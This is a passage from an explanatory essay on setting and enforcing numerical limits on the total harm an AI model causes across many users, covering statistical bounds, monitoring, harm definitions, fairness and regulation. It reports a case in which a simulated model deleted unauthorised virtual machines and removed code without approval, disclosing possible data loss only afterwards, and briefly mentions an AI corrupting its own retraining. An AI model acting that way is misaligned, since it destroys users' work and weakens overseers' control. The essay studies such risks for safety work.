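P(excess ≥ d and V ≤ v) ≤ exp(−d² / (2(v + bd/3)))

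In the running example, suppose the developer ensures that the users' risks, each judged at the time, never add up to more than 1,000. Then v is 1,000, and the probability of 1,100 harms is at most 0.79%, the same bound Bernstein's inequality gave for independent users. Azuma–Hoeffding, an older martingale bound, uses only the largest possible difference for each user, as *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) explains. It is therefore as useless here as Hoeffding's inequality.

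*Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection* (2023) gives a slightly looser version of the bound that holds at every moment up to a deadline. It puts the probability that the count is ever 100 harms above expectation during the month at no more than 1.1%. The developer can therefore check the total as often as it likes.

Freedman's inequality limits only how far harm deviates from the running sum of risks. A faulty update raises that sum, so the inequality doesn't protect against it unless the developer notices and acts.

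### Tracking the limit week by week

To use such a bound, the developer can subtract the harm so far from the limit at the end of each week and work out how much more it can permit. Suppose a model normally causes 250 harms a week, the limit for four weeks is 1,100, and a faulty update at the start of the four weeks raises the rate by half. The developer corrects the fault as soon as it finds it, and wants at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit after the correction.

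| Fault corrected | Harm so far | Expected harm permitted in the remaining weeks | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| After week 1 | 375 | 646 | 215 |
| After week 2 | 750 | 297 | 148 |
| After week 3 | 1,125 | None | None |

Even if the developer corrects the fault after one week, the normal rate of 250 a week would still take the total over the limit. The developer also has to make the model safer than it was before the fault or restrict its use for the rest of the month.

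The developer first has to notice the fault. Ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look at the data. If a developer ran a new test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) avoids this by treating monitoring as a series of bets. The monitor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets that harm is above the permitted rate. If the rate is acceptable, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the money has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000 units.

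In the running example, about 33 people come to harm each day. A monitor that bets on a 50% increase multiplies its money by 1.5 after each harm and shrinks it steadily between harms. If the rate has risen by 50%, the money typically reaches 1,000 units after about two days. This assumes the developer knows the normal rate and hears of every harm immediately.

Checking whether someone came to harm usually costs money. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore combines a small number of verified outcomes with many automatic predictions. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026), the monitor sees every request for free but pays to learn its outcome. That paper defines a safe model as one whose expected loss, given the past, never exceeds a threshold. Freedman's inequality needs the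 same kind of condition, so users' harms need not be independent.

### Formal risk budgets

Banerjee and Raju go beyond detection and give a guarantee for a fixed period ahead. CENTRY splits the risk of an AI system among its data, hardware and model, and gives each part a budget. Before each step, it estimates the probability that each part will exceed its budget at each of the next T steps, and intervenes if any of these probabilities is too high. To keep the probability of any violation during those steps at or below δ, each estimate plus its possible error must be at most δ/(3T). This is enough because the probability of any violation cannot exceed the sum of the 3T separate probabilities.

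If δ is 1% and there are four weekly steps, each estimate plus its error has to stay below about 0.083%. Confirming a probability that small from experience would take about 3,600 weeks without a violation, or nearly 70 years, by the same rule that gave 300,000 cases. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that calibration is not automatic and has to be established for each deployment. The budgets also apply to risk at each step, so a developer with a limit on the total would have to add up the steps and leave a safety margin.

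*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record of the harm an AI agent has done during a task and stops the agent when a risk score passes a threshold. It uses earlier tasks to choose the threshold so that the expected harm of the next task stays within a set limit. The guarantee covers only average harm, and it requires the next task to be statistically similar to the earlier ones. A fault that appears after those earlier tasks breaks this condition.

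What a developer can prove also depends on what it records. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much harm an agent would do under a stricter stopping rule, using only logs from before the change. If the logs showed that harm had occurred but not when, they could not show whether the new rule would have stopped the agent in time. The highest level of harm that the logs could not rule out was then up to 2.5 times as high as when they recorded the timing, and more logs of the same kind would not have removed this difference.

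### Delayed, invisible and irreversible harm

All these methods of correction depend on learning about harm soon enough to act. If a faulty update causes 500 extra harms a month and the injuries take six months to appear, about 3,000 people will have been harmed before the developer has reason to investigate. Christiano's bound grows in proportion to this delay, k. A monthly account would also show the limit as met in each of those months and would have to be revised later. For slow harms, the developer needs an early sign that predicts the eventual injury, and must also estimate how well the sign predicts it.

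Developers don't hear about every harm. If a developer hears of only 1 harm in 100, the betting monitor needs more than six months to detect the 50% increase that it could otherwise detect in two days. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to search users' responses for signs of unknown faults, since people often object when something has gone wrong. This can find faults that nobody thought to test for, but it misses those that users don't notice, such as a wrong medical answer that the user trusts.

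Harm that is invisible in any single conversation can still be measured across many people. If a chatbot shifts opinion by 1 percentage point, a randomized comparison of two groups of about 54,000 people each would probably detect it, but the developer first has to suspect the effect and decide to measure it. Christiano similarly warned that a world of low-stakes decisions can deteriorate in thousands of tiny steps if people cannot tell what the AI is doing.

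The low-stakes argument doesn't cover irreversible harm, because retraining can make an error less common but can't undo the damage already done. In one case from OpenAI's simulation of internal use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without the user's approval, shut down running processes and removed working copies of code. It later reported that unsaved work might have been lost.

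If one event could exceed the limit by itself, ρ is as large as the limit and the regret bound guarantees nothing useful. The developer then has to prevent the event before release or cap the damage it can do. The argument also requires that an AI system cannot quickly corrupt its own retraining or take resources out of human control, because correction might then be impossible.

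## What should count toward the limit, and who sets it?

A limit of 1,100 harms a month is not yet a complete rule. Whoever sets it also has to choose:

1. the unit, such as people injured, dollars lost or days of illness
2. the period over which harm adds up
3. the population, which may be only the model's users or also the people whom users harm
4. the comparison, which determines whether the limit covers harm that the model causes or all harm present among its users
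5. whether benefits to some people can offset harm to others

The period over which harms are counted affects both the safety margin and the timing of harm. Suppose the developer replaces the monthly limit with a yearly limit of 13,200. If harms are independent and α stays at 0.1%, the expected number of harms can rise from 1,002 to about 1,071 a month, because a larger total varies less relative to its size. But the yearly limit would also allow 5,000 harms in one month, as long as the other eleven averaged no more than about 745.

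*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses similar choices for limits on severe AI risks. A limit that covers fewer kinds of harm should be stricter, because each kind is a smaller part of the whole. For example, US regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards from rocket launches, but later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which is about the same as the old limits combined. Similarly, a developer that gave each of ten products its own limit of 1,100 harms would allow 11,000 in total.

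Koessler and colleagues also suggest that a limit could cover only direct effects. Such a limit would count harm to users and harm by malicious users, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

### Harm compared with what?

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm*, measure harm against a default, which is roughly the outcome that a person could reasonably expect. If u is the person's actual outcome, u′ the outcome under an alternative action and d the default, then:

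harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

Harm is zero unless the action caused the outcome. If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest that any of them gives. In one of the paper's examples, a waiter who receives the customary 20% tip is not harmed, even if the customer could have afforded 30%.

Suppose three people ask a model how to claim a refund, and people in their position can reasonably expect $70. One of them, User C, missed a deadline before asking, so no answer can help.

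| Refund | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | $100 | $20 | $40 |
| With the model's answer | $50 | $60 | $40 |
| With a fully correct answer | $100 | $100 | $40 |

The total harm depends on the rule:

| What counts as harm | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any shortfall from $70, whatever its cause | 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Any loss compared with not using the model | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
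| The same, with gains subtracted | 50 | −40 | 0 | 10 |
| Beckers and colleagues, compared with not using the model | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Beckers and colleagues, with a correct answer as a further alternative | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

The first rule measures harm present among users, like OpenAI's figures on users in distress. Under the third, B's gain cancels most of A's loss. Beckers and colleagues treat benefits separately from harms and allow a range of outcomes that are neither. Their approach suits a harm limit better, because the training problem already counts benefits as usefulness.

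The choice of alternative matters in medicine too. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 20% of patients die. Richens, Beard and Thompson define harm by comparing each treatment with no treatment. Under their definition, Treatment 1 harms nobody, and Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients whom it kills but who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues, who criticise that definition, put the figures at 16% and 20%. The 16% matches the share of patients who die on Treatment 1 but would have survived on Treatment 2.

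Comparing an AI model with no model shows whether people would be better off without it. Comparing its answer with a better one is a more demanding test and shows how much harm the developer could have prevented.

Rival models complicate the comparison. If a competitor's model would have given the user the same wrong answer, one could argue that neither model made any difference. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation under which the model that answered still counts as the cause, because the definition allows other facts to be held fixed, including the fact that the competitor's model did not answer.

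Beckers and colleagues also consider replacing probabilities with weights that reflect how people react to risk. Drivers, for example, tend to treat a 1 in 2 million chance of a fatal crash as zero. Such weights would defeat the purpose of a harm limit. If the developer gave zero weight to each user's 1 in 100,000 risk, it would calculate a total harm of zero, even though about 1,000 people would be harmed.

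### Equal totals, unequal risks

Suppose two models each cause 1,000 expected harms among 100 million users. The first exposes everyone to the same risk of 1 in 100,000. The second causes 800 of its harms among 1 million vulnerable people, whose risk is 80 in 100,000, about 400 times that of other users. If harms are independent, both models have almost the same probability of exceeding a limit of 1,100, so a limit on total harm can't be used to distinguish them.

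A separate limit on each person's risk would distinguish the two models. With a cap of 1 in 10,000 a month, the first passes easily and the second fails. The developer can't observe one person's probability of harm, so it has to estimate that probability from similar people. To show with 95% confidence that a group's rate of harm is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 representative cases from that group, with no harm in any of them.

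The developer could also set a limit for each group's total, but small groups need wide margins. The first model causes 10 expected harms among the vulnerable users. Their limit would have to be at least 21 to keep the chance of exceeding it below 0.1%. If 100 independent groups each have a 0.1% chance of exceeding their limit, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. The developer would therefore have to divide α among the groups, which widens the margins further.

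Beckers and colleagues propose a penalty that applies when a group's average harm exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount. The planner has to list the groups in advance. If the penalty is large enough, a policy that keeps every group within that amount always ranks above one that doesn't. However, the penalty is the same however far a group is over the threshold. A developer could also avoid it by raising the harm to everyone else. An absolute cap on each group's risk would not create that incentive.

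Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Safe for Whom?* that vulnerable users face different risks. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI judge then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with one of these profiles.

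For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge knew their circumstances. For users with low vulnerability, it stayed about the same or rose. In a second test, the questions included up to five facts about the user, so the models could adapt their answers. The score for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge who didn't know their circumstances.

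Kempermann and colleagues did not check the AI judge against human experts, and they used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability and topic. The scores are also ratings, not amounts of harm. But the drop appeared for all three models and both subjects. A developer whose grader is given only the conversation could therefore conclude that the model meets a limit for vulnerable users when it does not. Giving the grader more information would help, but it would reduce users' privacy.

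### Can many small harms outweigh a few grave ones?

Adding up harm also assumes that enough small harms can be worse than a death. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, but together they leave every victim in agony. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly.

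In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued against adding up harms across people without restriction. In his example, a worker named Jones is trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks, and the only way to free him at once is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon held that the station should interrupt it no matter how many viewers would miss part of the match. On this view, we should compare people's complaints one at a time, and no single viewer's complaint comes close to Jones's.

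In Parfit's case, the small harms add up to a grave harm for each victim, while Scanlon's viewers each suffer only a slight one. A chatbot that makes a lonely person slightly more isolated in each of a thousand conversations resembles Parfit's torturers. Scanlon could accept adding these effects together, because they all fall on one person. This is a reason to measure each user's total harm over the whole period instead of judging every answer separately. A chatbot that wastes one minute for each of 100 million people is closer to Scanlon's broadcast.

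Supporters of adding up harms across people can reply that the same choice comes up repeatedly. If a developer accepted any number of small harms to prevent one grave harm, and did so millions of times, the small harms could accumulate until everyone was badly off. Scanlon's view is also harder to apply to risks, because whether a complaint is slight or grave depends on when one assesses it. Before anyone uses the model in the running example, each user can complain only of a 1 in 100,000 risk. Afterwards, about 1,000 people can complain of an actual injury.

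Beckers and colleagues discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Most people think one death is worse than any number of moderate headaches. They also think exposing 5 million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death from a poisonous gas is worse than causing one death. Yet if 5 million people each take the same risk by driving to buy headache tablets, most people think relieving the headaches is worth it. Together, these judgements seem to imply that the headaches are both better and worse than one death.

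Beckers and colleagues answer that people ignore the familiar risk of driving and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas. That may explain the judgements, but it doesn't justify them, since five people would die on average in either case. Consent may matter as well, because the drivers accept a risk to relieve their own headaches, while the gas imposes one on people who gain nothing.

A developer can partly avoid the dispute by setting separate limits for deaths, serious injuries and minor harms. A single limit on total harm requires an exchange rate between them. If a death counts as 100,000 and a wasted hour as 1, wasting an hour of time for each of 100 million users is as bad as 1,000 deaths. Separate limits avoid this problem, but they require sharp boundaries between categories and don't help the developer choose between two models that each break a different limit.

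### Numerical limits in other fields

Regulators in other industries have long set numerical limits. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1 million.

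A common approach is to require operators to reduce risk between two such levels until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI developer could follow the same rule. It would then have to make cheap improvements even when it was below the harm limit, whereas a chance constraint alone gives it no reason to.

Many fields also limit the probability of large accidents, using a line on a graph of frequency against number of deaths. The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists such guidelines for US dams and Dutch flood protection. If the line has a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely, which keeps expected deaths constant. The rule that Koessler and colleagues cite from the Dutch nuclear industry is steeper:

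| Deaths | Yearly probability permitted by the Dutch rule | With a slope of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

Each point on the line is a chance constraint, so the line works like Rockafellar's staircase of limits with very small steps. But these rules usually concern deaths in a single event. If a model contributed to 1,000 separate deaths in a year, no single event would reach even the lowest level in the table.

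Limits on individual risk cover separate deaths, but they don't cap the total. An annual limit of 1 in 1 million, which many regulators use, would allow 100 expected deaths a year among 100 million users and 1,000 among a billion. US launch rules limit both individual and total risk. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, they cap the risk per launch at 1 in 10,000 for the public as a whole and 1 in 1 million for the most endangered individual.

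For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probabilities cited by Koessler and colleagues range from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically compared costs and benefits.

### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies state how much risk they will accept, then use that number to help set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of some ability, such as skill at cyberattacks, that triggers extra safety measures. Companies would base most decisions on these thresholds because risk estimates are too unreliable, especially for catastrophes with no past cases to learn from.

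This objection is weaker for harm spread over many users, because there are many past cases to learn from. Capability is also a poor guide to this kind of harm, since a more capable model may give fewer wrong medical answers. A direct limit on harm makes more sense here than for rare catastrophes, although errors in the measured rate still require a wide margin.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies compare their risk estimates with tiers they define in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, but each company decides how much risk is acceptable. A template by METR, based mainly on the code's third draft, names four unacceptable risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the most likely of the four to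 consist of small effects on many people.

### What the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or a model that evades control. Wrong medical advice that injured 1,000 people separately would not count. Even if a court treated the injuries as a single incident because one faulty update caused them all, they would not obviously fit any of these categories.

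MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that an earlier draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That wording might have included repeated harms, but it required a dangerous capability. The final law leaves developers to define their own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

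The EU AI Act is broader. Its current definitions, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, include three that bear on harm to many users:

- A serious incident includes one that directly or indirectly leads to a single death or serious harm to one person's health. Separate grave harms can therefore count, but slight ones don't.
- A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. This can include small harms to many people, but only if the conduct is unlawful.
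- A systemic risk can arise from a model's reach or its foreseeable effects on public health or society as a whole. It doesn't have to involve a single event.

The definition of systemic risk comes closest to total harm, and the Act's preamble includes harmful bias and discrimination among its examples. But the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so it is unclear whether ordinary errors qualify. None of the three definitions sets a number for total harm. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the definitions unchanged but postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

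Reporting rules don't produce a total either. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents and widespread infringements. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, points out that some harms, such as the effects of AI companions on human relationships, rarely appear as individual incidents.

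Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the limits, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm falls on others. They also warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. In the refund example, changing the definition of harm moved the total from 60 to 10, so a regulator that set only the numerical limit would leave much of the decision to the developer. The regulator would also have to specify the comparison and check how the developer applied it.
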